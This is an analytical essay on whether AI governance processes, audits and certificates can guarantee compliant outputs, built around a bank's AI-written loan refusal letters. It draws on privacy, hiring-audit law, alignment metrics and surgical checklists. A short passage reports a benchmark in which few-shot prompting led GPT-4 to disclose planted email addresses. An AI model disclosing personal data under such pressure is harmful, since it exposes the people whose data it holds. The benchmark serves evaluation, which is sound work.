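An old survey method shows how a procedure can satisfy the inequality. A researcher asks people whether they have ever missed a loan payment, and each person tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has missed a payment says "yes" with probability ¾, and someone who has not says "yes" with probability ¼. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 3, as do the probabilities of "no", so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A "yes" doesn't prove that the person missed a payment, but the researcher can still estimate the share of people who did. If 40 per cent of a large sample say "yes", about 30 per cent have missed a payment.

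Differential privacy is a condition on the distribution of outputs, so nobody can tell from one published table whether the procedure that produced it complies. Testing wouldn't prove compliance either, because the inequality must hold for every possible pair of datasets. A short proof is enough to show that the coin-tossing survey complies, but real software is more complicated.

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is meant for organisations that have to judge privacy claims, such as a software vendor's promise that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the database. It arranges the relevant factors in a pyramid. At the top are ε and the "unit of privacy", which is whatever the two datasets differ by. The lower layers include the correctness of the algorithms, the security of the system and the way the organisation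 collects its data. A mistake in a lower layer can undermine the guarantee at the top, since a small ε gives little protection if someone can steal the original records.

A vendor who states ε without the unit of privacy has left out part of the criterion. Suppose the advertised ε is 0.1, but the two datasets differ by one transaction instead of one customer. For a customer with 200 transactions, the guarantee weakens to an ε of 20, which is no protection in practice.

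Even a correct guarantee covers only part of what people mean by privacy. If the bank's statistics show that graduates of a certain college often default, another lender may use this against the applicant, even though her own data barely affected the statistics. The definition also does not set an acceptable value for ε. It is still a good model for other norms, because anyone who disagrees with the choice of ε or the unit can identify exactly what they dispute.

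### A published ratio with no pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a calculation much like the bank's approval ratio but sets no threshold. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to get an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes as the rate at which the tool selects people in a race or gender category, divided by the rate for the most favoured category.

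The law therefore has a metric but no criterion for the tool's results. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.30 can comply by publishing the ratio, but any employer who keeps the audit private breaks the law, even if the tool's ratio is perfect. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It covers them only if they rely solely on the tool's score, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software but have different duties because their recruiters treat the score differently.

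*Null Compliance* shows how hard this makes it for an outsider to judge compliance. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not conclude that the 373 employers without a discoverable audit had failed to publish a required one, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the law. They call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

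The published audits may understate how often hiring tools in New York violate the four-fifths rule. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule. Several also reported clients who had paid for an audit and then not published it. An employer with a low ratio has a good reason not to publish, since the ratio does not violate Local Law 144 but could help someone sue under another law. The audits also left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of these were for indigenous groups.

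Adding a threshold of 0.80 to the law would make the metric more like a criterion, but it would give employers with low ratios even more reason to decide that their tools were not covered. The law would also need to define more firmly which tools it covers.

The New York State Comptroller later examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about these tools never reached the responsible department. City officials had reviewed 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. Part of the difference may be due to careless work, because the officials had not used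 their own enforcement workbook. A formal criterion would not have prevented carelessness, but two teams checking a published ratio against 0.80 would have had much less room to disagree.

### Scores for evidence and documents

*AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes the pass mark that it finds missing from existing frameworks. Its AI Deployment Authorisation Score (ADAS) consists of five scores from 0 to 100, for risk (R), alignment (A), externality (E), control (C) and auditability (T). Each jurisdiction sets thresholds τ for each field of use. By default, it approves a deployment only if:

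min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

Using the minimum means a good score in one area cannot make up for a bad one in another. If the bank's system scored 90, 85, 88, 95 and 60 against thresholds of 70, it would fail because of its 60 for auditability. In safety-critical fields, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also reach the threshold.

Only some of the five scores concern outputs. Alignment is the most direct, because it measures how far the system's behaviour conforms to human goals, professional norms and regulations. Risk and externality concern the consequences of outputs, including harm and discrimination, although externality also covers lost jobs, which no test of the bank's letters could measure. Control concerns whether people can override the system or shut it down, and auditability concerns logs and records. A system could therefore be refused permission because of poor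 records even if every letter it wrote was true. A refusal does not show that the outputs were bad, although good records may be a sensible condition for a licence.

The decision rule is formal, but its input scores are not yet. The proposal bases them on verifiable evidence and standard test suites but gives no formula for calculating them. It also defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, so, taken literally, a more harmful system would score higher and pass more easily. A high score is presumably meant to indicate low risk, but a regulator could not use the rule until someone wrote that down.

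Before any scoring, the ADAS software checks that the required documents are present and that nobody has altered them. It uses cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file that change when the file changes. A hash can show that the bank's report on false letters hasn't changed since the bank submitted it in March, but it can't show that the report is accurate.

Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, evaluates documents instead of outputs. He takes his model from aviation, where engineers must be able to trace every software requirement forward to a test and back to a requirement of the wider system. Zietsman accepts that engineers cannot trace an AI system's behaviour to requirements in the same way. But the instructions and policies that govern the system are fixed texts, so an assessor can examine them separately. His framework, PromptQ, has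 seven principles, including that a document should define success, state the limits of the system's task and specify when the document itself needs to be checked again. He cites a companion study in which 37 per cent of AI governance documents fell below the quality threshold.

A score like this could serve as a formal criterion for documents if assessors applied it consistently. It would not be a criterion for letters, because the bank's instructions could satisfy all seven principles and a letter from the language model could still contain a made-up reason. Zietsman doesn't claim otherwise. His framework is more useful at an earlier stage, because the bank cannot test its letters against instructions that never define a correct letter. One of his examples is the instruction to "review outputs before accepting them", which is inadequate because it doesn't specify what reviewers should look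 for or what to do when they find a fault.

By contrast, Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes scoring the outputs themselves. A language model judge rates each AI recommendation as high, medium or low on whether it is consistent with the applicable policy and on whether evidence supports the reasons given. A recommendation rated medium or low on either criterion goes to a human expert. In his hypothetical example, an AI system advises a lender to reject a mortgage application because of the applicant's short employment history. The judge rates the advice as consistent with the lender's policy but low on evidence, because research shows that short employment history is a weak predictor of default once income stability is taken into account.

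This proposal applies to outputs and has a threshold, but the condition depends on how the judge reads a prose policy. Tempest-Walters therefore requires the judge to agree with human experts before anyone relies on it. He sets a minimum weighted kappa of 0.61, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect agreement. He leaves testing at scale to future work.

The refused applicant wants to know whether the reasons in her letter were the bank's reasons. Even a perfectly reliable judge would not settle this, because the rating for evidence concerns whether short employment history is a good reason to expect default. A letter would get a high rating for citing a good predictor and a low rating for citing a poor one, whether or not it gave the bank's actual reasons.

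### Benchmarks, reward models and constitutions

A benchmark score, a reward model or a written constitution is not a formal criterion by itself, although developers often cite them as evidence that a language model behaves well.

A benchmark score is a metric on a fixed set of questions. It becomes a criterion only when it has a threshold, and then only for those questions. For example, real applicants may include people with two mortgages and no salary, whom the test's writers never considered.

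A reward model gives a number r(x, y) to any output y for any input x. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of outputs and use its scores to train the language model, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model is entirely mathematical and works on almost any input, but it has no natural pass mark. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂). Adding 5 points to the score of every possible letter to one applicant would leave those probabilities unchanged, so a fixed threshold could be strict for one applicant and lenient for another.

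A reward model may also lack the context. If people chose between two refusal letters without seeing the applicant's points, they could judge how clear and tactful each letter was, but not whether it was true.

A written constitution is a set of principles for how a model should behave. In constitutional AI, developers train the model using feedback from an AI system guided by such principles. A constitution applies to far more situations than a benchmark and states its norms openly, but it lacks the condition φ. For example, the principle "Be honest with the people you write to" does not settle whether a letter may give two of four true reasons. Someone would still have to formalise the constitution's normative constraints.

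### Two mathematical definitions of alignment

Some researchers have tried to define alignment itself mathematically. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. For each value, such as safety, every move between states has a preference score R between −1 and 1. A norm is a rule about which actions a system may take, so it determines which paths through the states are possible. To find how well a norm aligns with a value, they average the scores of the moves along each path and then average over all the paths:

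D = (1/|P|) × Σₚ [(1/|p|) × Σ R(moves in path p)]

Here |P| is the number of paths and |p| is the number of moves in path p. In their example, a self-driving car can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. If the norm is "always drive slowly", the car stays safe, no move makes anything better or worse, and D is 0. If the norm is "drive fast when safe", the car may become unsafe, for a score of −0.2, and then have an accident, for a score of −0.4. The average over all paths is about −0.22, so driving slowly is better aligned with safety.

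This allows comparisons between norms, but the formula sets no value of D at which a norm counts as aligned. It also treats all paths as equally likely, which Barez and Torr acknowledge is a simplification. An accident that happens once in a million journeys would affect D as much as one that happens every day. D measures changes rather than how good or bad a state is, so a car that began in an accident and stayed there would also score 0.

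The user has to supply the states, the actions, the norms and, most importantly, the preference scores. If people disagree, the formula averages their preferences. Barez and Torr recognise that other ways of combining them could give a different result. They also say nobody has yet validated the measure empirically.

D would also measure the wrong thing for the bank, because it assumes that the system follows the norm being evaluated. It might help the bank decide whether "name the two largest shortfalls" serves the value of honesty, which is a question of validation, but it could not show whether the letters name those shortfalls.

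Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes a definition with a pass mark. He simulates a system many times in a range of possible futures and records what happens in each. The system's policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, is admissible if:

p ≤ ε and CVaR ≤ κ

The number p is the estimated probability that a simulated sequence of events violates a stated constraint. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5 per cent. The thresholds are κ and ε, which is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy. The constraint applies to a sequence of actions, while the two thresholds apply to the distribution of those sequences.

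Duffey's worked example compares an aggressive policy with a cautious one over 20 steps. Conditions start normal but have a 2 per cent chance at each step of turning bad permanently. The aggressive policy gains 1.2 for each normal step and the cautious policy gains 1.0. Both lose 2 for each bad step, and the aggressive policy loses another 10 when conditions turn bad. A total of −40 or lower violates the constraint.

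The policies do almost equally well on average, at 8.75 for the aggressive one and 8.87 for the cautious one. The cautious policy violates the constraint only if conditions turn bad at the first step, a 2 per cent chance. The aggressive policy violates it if they turn bad at any of the first four steps, a chance of 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 per cent. Duffey's 200,000 simulations of each policy gave nearly the same figures. The average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases was about 47 for the aggressive policy and 38 for the cautious one.

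Duffey concludes that only the cautious policy is admissible, but the example gives no values for ε or κ. If ε were 5 per cent, only the cautious policy would meet the first condition, whereas both policies would meet it at 10 per cent and neither would at 1 per cent. He acknowledges that such thresholds are "institutional decisions, not objective truths".

Besides the thresholds, Duffey leaves the user to decide which futures to simulate, how likely they are, what counts as a loss, and which outcomes violate a constraint. All his results depend on these choices. Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme that seeks proofs about how AI systems behave, similarly depends on a model of the world. Duffey's approach usefully treats human approval as part of the policy under test, so if the bank added a reviewer who approved every letter without reading it, the simulated outcomes would not improve.

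The definition is formal once the user has made all these choices, but it doesn't require the choices to be good. A bank that counted only its own credit losses and listed no constraint on its letters could find its system admissible even while those letters gave thousands of applicants false reasons.

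## Whether a sound process can stand in for a test of outputs

The bank cannot prove from its certificate that the applicant's letter is true. A defender of governance processes might reply that it shouldn't have to, because an organisation that does everything a good process asks of it will end up with compliant outputs anyway. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The bank follows its governance process.
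2. By following it, the bank identifies the norms that apply to its outputs.
3. The bank sets an adequate threshold for each norm.
4. Its tests find any violations.
5. It corrects the violations.
6. Therefore its outputs comply with the norms.

The conclusion more or less follows from the five premises. Most of them are only hard to satisfy in practice, but the one about thresholds has a problem that more diligence would not solve.

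### Following the process and finding the norm

Organisations often believe they are following a process when they are not. A well-studied example is the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. It has 19 items, which surgical teams confirm aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Hospitals in Colorado reported that such checklists were standard practice, but a statewide survey found that teams used them inconsistently. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, therefore had trained staff watch operations in ten hospitals. According to *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist; Systematic Review*, teams started the checklist in more than 90 per cent of cases, but completion rates varied widely between studies and were lowest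 for the last stage, at under 50 per cent. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital and blamed the way the hospital had introduced the list.

If the Massachusetts Attorney General is right that Earnest's fair-lending certifications were missing, that is the same kind of failure in lending. This premise is still the easiest of the five to defend, because an auditor can more easily notice that a document is missing than that a review board approved one without reading it.

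Frameworks also help organisations identify norms, because a long list of risks makes the bank less likely to forget one. In *The Unified Control Framework*, Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) link about 50 risk scenarios in 15 categories to 42 controls, which are governance actions such as restricting access to a system or documenting it. Their employer, Credo AI, sells governance software. A bank that worked through their list would at least have to consider whether it can explain its decisions.

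A heading in a list can name a risk without stating a norm. The bank's risk register has an entry for inaccurate letters, which its staff might take to mean letters with the wrong name or loan amount. On that reading, they could follow every step correctly and never ask whether the reasons given in the letters are true. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) count at least 74 published classifications of AI risk and complain that almost all stop at naming the risks. They work for Eticas, an audit firm with a commercial interest in the next step, but their criticism seems fair.

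### The adequate threshold

Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate the next step with one worked example, the leaking of personal data. They use published benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, a model from 2023. In the benchmark, researchers put email addresses into the text the model was working with and then tried to make it reveal them. The model revealed none when they simply asked, 51 per cent after they showed it one example of a model disclosing such data, and 84 per cent after three.

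The firm converts these rates into severity bands from 0 to 5. The worst band starts at a disclosure rate of 60 per cent for data that a user has put into the conversation and 30 per cent for data that the model memorised in training. The threshold for memorised data is lower because the user may have no idea that the data is there, but the firm does not derive either number from a law or a procedure. It calls the bands a first calibration that it will refine, and adds that in regulated settings a single leak may be serious whatever the rate.

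Somebody always has to choose numbers like these, so the word "adequate" in the argument is ambiguous. It might mean that any system that stays within the threshold respects the norm. The argument then works, but only because the bank has a correct formal criterion. Or it might mean that the bank chose the threshold by following the recommended steps. The bank then needs no independent criterion, but the conclusion no longer follows, because a bank can consult widely, document everything and still settle on a rate of false letters that would be unlawful.

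It may well be true that a good process usually leads to good thresholds. Consulting lawyers and past applicants, for example, is probably a better way for the bank to set a limit than leaving it to one engineer. But in that case the process has helped the bank produce a criterion, not replaced it.

For one kind of norm, a sound process can stand in for a test of outputs. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls contrasted a fair gamble with a criminal trial. If the players bet freely and nobody cheats, any result of the gamble is fair, because there is no separate standard for who ought to win. Rawls called this pure procedural justice. Similarly, if the bank had one subsidised loan left and two equally deserving applicants, it could draw lots, and evidence that it drew them properly would be enough to show that the result was fair. A trial has a separate standard, whether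 the defendant committed the crime, so a court that follows every rule can still convict an innocent person. The true-reasons constraint is like the trial, because the bank can prepare its letter carefully and still fail to name the factors that determined the refusal.

Choosing a tolerated error rate may be partly like the gamble. If the law would accept anything from 1 to 3 per cent, there may be no right answer within that range, and it could be enough that the right people chose the figure openly. But once they have chosen it, whether the letters stay within it is a question of fact.

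### Finding and correcting violations

Even with a good threshold, a test can find violations only under the conditions it covers. An auditor who had only asked the model for the email addresses would have reported a leak rate of zero. Averaging the three rates would have given 45 per cent and hidden how the model's refusals collapsed under slight pressure. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore grade a system by its worst result and record separately whether the other results were also bad.

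Systems that act as well as write are harder to test. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) reviews 24 papers, standards and other documents on AI agents. One study it discusses found that a model's refusal to do something harmful in text does not reliably carry over to its use of software tools. If the bank's system can also close an application or request documents, the bank can learn little about those actions from passing tests of its letters. The review adds that governance frameworks state what organisations must control, but not where in a running system to check a limit or how to block an action that exceeds it, so the bank's engineers have to work that out themselves.

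The premise about correction is ambiguous too. Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 people a year, tests a random 500 of the letters and finds 12 that give false reasons. It writes to those 12 applicants and records the violations as corrected. If the sample is typical, about 228 of the other 9,500 letters also give false reasons, and nobody has corrected them. To make the conclusion true, the bank would have to find what caused the errors, fix it and check which earlier letters it had affected. Its procedure might require this, but then someone needs a rule for deciding which of the 9,500 letters gave false reasons.

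### Four banks

Following a process and having compliant outputs are logically independent, meaning that each can occur with or without the other. Each of these four banks is possible:

| | Letters give the true reasons | Letters give false reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows its process** | Ashford Bank tests its letters every six months, and its software names the two factors on which each applicant fell furthest short. | Birch Bank also tests every six months. It retrains its scoring model a week after a test, and the letters go on naming the old model's factors until the next one. |
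| **Has no process to speak of** | Cole Bank has no risk register or review board. It scores applicants with a simple points table, and a program prints the two largest shortfalls. | Dunn Bank lets a language model write the letters without giving it the scores, and the model makes up plausible reasons. |

Birch Bank is a difficult case for a defender of process because its staff followed every step and still sent false letters. A defender can rightly reply that the process should require a new test whenever the bank retrains the model. But the bank learned that its process needed improving only because somebody compared the letters with the scores. A defender could also add a requirement that the letters pass this comparison. Nobody could then follow the process and send false letters, but only because the process would include a criterion for outputs.

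Cole Bank causes less trouble in practice, although its supervisors would probably still object. Its letters are true today, but it has no process for checking whether they are still true later.

How much a bank's process shows about its letters depends partly on how common each kind of bank is, which the table does not show. If nearly all banks resembled Ashford or Dunn, knowing that a bank followed a good process would be strong evidence about its letters, even though process and letters remain logically separate.

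### What a certificate adds to the odds

Suppose that half of all lenders' AI systems comply with the true-reasons constraint, and that 90 per cent of the compliant systems and 60 per cent of the non-compliant ones earn a certificate for their governance. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Out of 1,000 systems, 500 comply and 450 of those have a certificate. The other 500 do not comply, and 300 of those have one. There are 750 certified systems in all, so the probability that a certified system complies is:

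450 ÷ (450 + 300) = 0.60

The certificate raises the probability of compliance from 50 to 60 per cent. This is evidence, but few people who cared about false letters would rely on it alone. The absence of a certificate is more informative, because only 50 of the 250 systems without one comply, which lowers the probability to 20 per cent. A regulator with few inspectors could sensibly send them to the uncertified lenders first.

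The strength of a certificate as evidence depends on how much more often compliant systems earn it than non-compliant ones. Here the rates are 90 and 60 per cent, so compliant systems earn it one and a half times as often. If auditors became strict enough to certify only 10 per cent of non-compliant systems, a certificate would raise the probability of compliance from 50 to 90 per cent. If 90 per cent of non-compliant systems could get one, the probability would stay at 50 per cent. A law that rewards certificates could increase the share of non-compliant systems that are certified, because lenders with poor systems would have more reason to obtain a certificate.

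A second certificate would raise the probability from 60 to about 69 per cent if the same 90 and 60 per cent applied and its auditors' mistakes were independent of the first auditors' mistakes. But two auditors of management systems are likely to read many of the same policies and records, so they will often miss the same faults, and the increase will be smaller.

To replace the invented figures with real ones, researchers would have to check which systems comply in a sample of certified and uncertified ones. They would need a way of judging outputs that doesn't rely on the certificates, since the value of the certificates is what they want to measure. So researchers would have to test outputs even to support the modest claim that a good process is evidence of good outputs.

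### What happened when surgeons adopted a checklist

Researchers in surgery have done this kind of work, because they can count deaths and complications independently of a hospital's paperwork. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the WHO checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The share of patients who had a major complication in hospital fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent, and the share who died fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent.

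These are large effects for a checklist that took each hospital between a week and a month to introduce. But every hospital in the study adopted it, so there was no comparison group, and something else may have improved at the same time. Haynes and colleagues kept the study to less than a year to make this less likely. They also could not rule out the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to work better when they know someone is observing them, although the results were much the same whether or not a researcher was in the operating room.

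The study also measured how well the teams followed the process, by recording whether each patient received all six safety measures in a set, such as antibiotics within an hour before the incision. The share who did rose from 34.2 to 56.7 per cent overall, but at individual hospitals a larger rise in this share did not always come with a larger fall in complications. At one hospital, the share stayed at 94 per cent while complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. At another, the share rose from 3.6 to 55.3 per cent, but complications fell only from 7.8 to 6.3 per cent.

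At the hospital where complications fell most, from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent, no patient received all six measures in either period, so an auditor who looked only for full compliance would have concluded that nothing had improved. The teams there almost never documented an airway assessment, one of the six measures, before the change, and never did so afterwards. But they gave antibiotics on time to 96.2 per cent of the patients who needed them, up from 29.8 per cent, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent.

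Results from larger programmes disagree. Ontario expected all its hospitals to use a checklist and made them report publicly on whether they did. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after the checklist was introduced. It is the largest study in the review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, which gives its size as about 109,000 patients before and 106,000 after. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the risk of complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The checklist may still have prevented some deaths, since the results are compatible with a fall of up to about a fifth. They are not compatible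 with a drop in complications close to the one Haynes and colleagues found.

In Scotland, by contrast, Ramsay and colleagues (2019) associated the national introduction of the checklist with a relative fall of 36.6 per cent in deaths among surgical patients. Another review, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, found mixed results across 25 studies. In one American programme of checklists and team training, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 per cent, but deaths across all kinds of surgery hardly changed. In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) examined three studies that pooled earlier results. All three favoured the checklist, but he rated confidence in them as "critically low" because of flaws in the studies, including how they combined the earlier results and how they assessed whether unfavourable results had gone unpublished. Most of the underlying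 research was also observational, which is another reason for caution.

The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that hospitals can adopt the same checklist in very different ways. In the study by Haynes and colleagues, each hospital had a local leader, management support, and training based on its own weaknesses. A hospital that must report its use of the checklist to a ministry may only tick the boxes. This explanation is plausible but not proven, and the Ontario study may also have been too short to show benefits that took time to appear.

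Knowing which process an organisation such as the bank has adopted leaves a lot of uncertainty about what the process achieves. The size of the effects from surgical checklists doesn't carry over to most AI governance, because the checklists have two advantages. A surgical team uses the checklist for each patient, minutes before the operation, whereas the bank's review board meets quarterly and never sees an individual letter. Doctors also already knew that some of the items worked, since earlier trials had shown that well-timed antibiotics prevent infections. Few tasks in AI governance have such evidence behind them. Eisenberg and colleagues treat a full set of completed tasks as evidence that an organisation has implemented a control, but they assume that the control then reduces the risk by a "non-negligible" amount.

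### Certified firms and factories

Older management-system standards in industry offer a closer comparison to the bank's certificate, because ISO/IEC 42001 shares their structure. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001, the quality standard, with similar companies that did not, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not. None of this shows that their products got better, since a company can sell more after certification because large customers insist on a certificate.

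The evidence on ISO 14001, the environmental standard, bears more directly on the question because pollution is a factory's output. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Those with ISO 14001 certificates reduced their emissions more than those without. The difference remained after Potoski and Prakash accounted for each facility's past emissions and compliance record, which they did because cleaner or better-run factories might be more likely to seek certificates. ISO 14001 sets no limit on emissions, just as ISO/IEC 42001 sets none on false letters, so this is good evidence that a management standard can improve outputs without prescribing them.

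The ISO 14001 evidence gives weaker support for replacing a test of outputs with a sound process. A factory can cut its emissions faster than its neighbours and still exceed its legal limit, and the certificate would not reveal this. Regulators knew which factories had improved because American facilities must report their emissions in standard units, whether or not they have a certificate. There is no similar register of false refusal letters, so nobody could currently detect whether ISO/IEC 42001 has the same kind of effect on lenders that ISO 14001 seems to have had on factories.

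### Why regulators choose process anyway

Despite these doubts, governments often regulate by process, and they have good reasons. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three stages at which a regulator can intervene. It can tell companies what equipment or methods to use, set limits on the results, or require companies to analyse their own risks and plan how to reduce them. They call the last approach management-based regulation, and food safety is one of their main examples. A food manufacturer must work out where contamination could enter its production line and how to control it at each point.

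Coglianese and Lazer argue that if companies are alike, the regulator can prescribe one method for all of them. If it can measure results cheaply, it can set a limit and let each company decide how to meet it. Management-based regulation is most attractive when companies differ and the results are hard to measure. In food safety, for example, testing a can of soup destroys it, so a company can't test every can, and the company knows its own machinery better than any inspector does.

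There is some evidence that requiring a sound process can work in place of testing outputs. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Bennear used data on about 31,000 American manufacturing plants, some of them in the 14 states that required plants to plan how they would prevent pollution. Plants under these laws cut their toxic chemical releases more than other plants did, although the laws set no reduction target.

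Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the idea to AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails*. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules about how it must operate. A limit written for chatbots would make little sense for a model that detects tumours, and might be out of date by the time it became law. They propose that regulators instead require companies to manage their own systems' risks under continuous human oversight. The title likens fixed rules to guardrails, and this oversight to a leash that lets a dog explore while a person holds the other end.

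This is a strong objection to a single output rule for all AI, but it is weaker against a rule for one well-understood kind of output. American lenders differ greatly in size and software, yet Regulation B requires all of them to state their actual reasons for refusing credit. The rule has lasted through the change from loan officers to scoring models because it covers the letter and leaves the choice of technology to the lender. The results are also easier to measure than in the soup factory, since the bank can compare every letter with the stored scores without destroying anything. Under Coglianese and Lazer's conditions, the case for relying on process is therefore weakest for outputs like the refusal letter. It is much stronger for a norm such as "the system should treat vulnerable customers with respect", for which nobody has an easy and reliable test.

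Outsiders can also often inspect a process without running the system. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), by the Netherlands Court of Audit, found that only three of the nine met the court's basic requirements, which covered matters such as responsibility, data quality and privacy. A missing process can also explain why outputs go wrong. If Earnest's menu of reasons did lack factors that its models used, comparing the two whenever a model changed would have caught this before the first wrong letter went out. Testing the letters could have revealed the errors only after the system had produced some, and might not have shown their cause.

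### Evidence about AI governance itself

No published study seems to have compared the outputs of organisations that follow an AI governance framework with the outputs of those that do not. The closest is Simons and Broniatowski's *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026), which simulated consumer lending to find out whether people in different jobs could turn the NIST framework into working controls on an AI system. A language model, GPT-5.5, stood in for real lenders by playing four roles: a top executive, the head of a business line, a middle manager and the person responsible for the system.

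Each simulated employee faced one of three problems: a weakly justified refusal in a borderline case, lending patterns that suggested a disparity affecting a protected group, or staff who had begun to rely on the system in ways nobody intended. The system was either a risk-scoring model or a language model that assisted the underwriters, who decide on loans. The four roles, two systems and three problems made 24 combinations, and the researchers generated five responses for each, or 120 in total. A language model then scored every response.

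All 120 responses in the simulation received full marks for understanding the role and for turning the framework into suitable local tasks. Only 57 received full marks for "governance value", meaning the work would help the organisation see problems, make decisions or correct mistakes. Only 22 described a concrete way the work would plausibly make harm less likely or less serious. So it was easy to produce activity that fitted the framework, but much harder to show how it might reduce risk.

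All 30 responses from top executives achieved governance value, compared with 6 of 30 from middle managers and 3 of 30 from the people responsible for the system. Simons and Broniatowski attribute this to authority, because those closest to a system often see a problem first but cannot pause the system or pay for a repair. Results also differed by type of system. Plausible risk reduction appeared in 17 of 60 responses about the scoring model but only 5 of 60 about the underwriters' assistant. The scoring model has thresholds and error rates that a manager can adjust, whereas the assistant's influence depends on how much underwriters trust it and how they word their decisions.

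The evidence for these findings is thin, though they will sound plausible to anyone who has worked in a large organisation. The study involved no real employees, lenders or loan decisions, and the researchers accept that their scoring method is not a validated measurement. Some of the findings are also partly built into the method. A response could not score well on translating the framework into governance unless it connected the work to someone with authority, which favoured executives. The rubric also assumed that risk reduction could only follow from governance value, which explains why no response achieved the first without the second. The 22 successes are descriptions that a language model rated as successful, and nobody checked whether any letter or decision would have changed.

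Other work on AI governance does not fill the gap. Koch and Wellbrock combine existing sources and present no new experiments. Eisenberg and colleagues call their framework validated because they could map its controls to the requirements of Colorado's original AI act. This mapping shows that the controls cover the law's requirements, but not whether they change what any system does.

A direct study could use ordinary methods. Researchers could recruit forty lenders, some of which planned to seek certification in the following year, and compare a random sample of each lender's refusal letters with its scoring records before and after that year. Following the same lenders over time would help to distinguish the effect of certification from the tendency, if there is one, for careful lenders to apply. It would be harder to persuade lenders to open their records and to agree on a single definition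 of a false reason, which researchers would need in order to compare results across lenders.

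## Turning a written norm into a formula

Forty lenders could all promise to give true reasons and still disagree about which letters break the promise. Before a machine can check letters against this norm, somebody has to decide whose norm it is, what its terms refer to, which facts count and what exceptions apply, and each decision changes which letters pass.

### The refusal letter, step by step

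The bank could take the true-reasons constraint from Regulation B, from its own policy or from what applicants want to know. The regulation requires less explanation than a refused applicant would like. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) treats law as a necessary but not sufficient standard for AI behaviour. On that view, the bank would formalise the regulation first and could then add a stricter rule.

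The bank must next decide what counts as a reason. Suppose the scoring model uses forty factors and the bank groups them under two headings, "your finances" and "your history". Nearly every letter naming both headings would be true, but none would be useful to an applicant. Treating each factor as a separate reason would make the letters informative, but would also give the bank more ways to get one wrong. American law requires specific reasons, but the bank still has to interpret "specific".

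The bank must also decide which facts the letter has to match. Suppose a credit bureau has mixed up two people's files, so the bank's record shows two years of borrowing when the applicant has ten. The model takes off points for a short credit history, and the letter cites that as a reason. The letter is wrong about the applicant's history, but it passes because the constraint only checks whether it describes the decision accurately. To catch the mistake, the bank would need another criterion for the accuracy of its data.

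Exceptions are easy to forget. Suppose the bank refuses an application because it suspects a stolen identity, and another law forbids it to reveal that it has reported the suspicion. If the formula has no exception for this, the bank cannot write a lawful letter that passes. But if the exception is too broad, such as "unless disclosure could harm the bank", almost any letter will pass.

### What "determined" could mean

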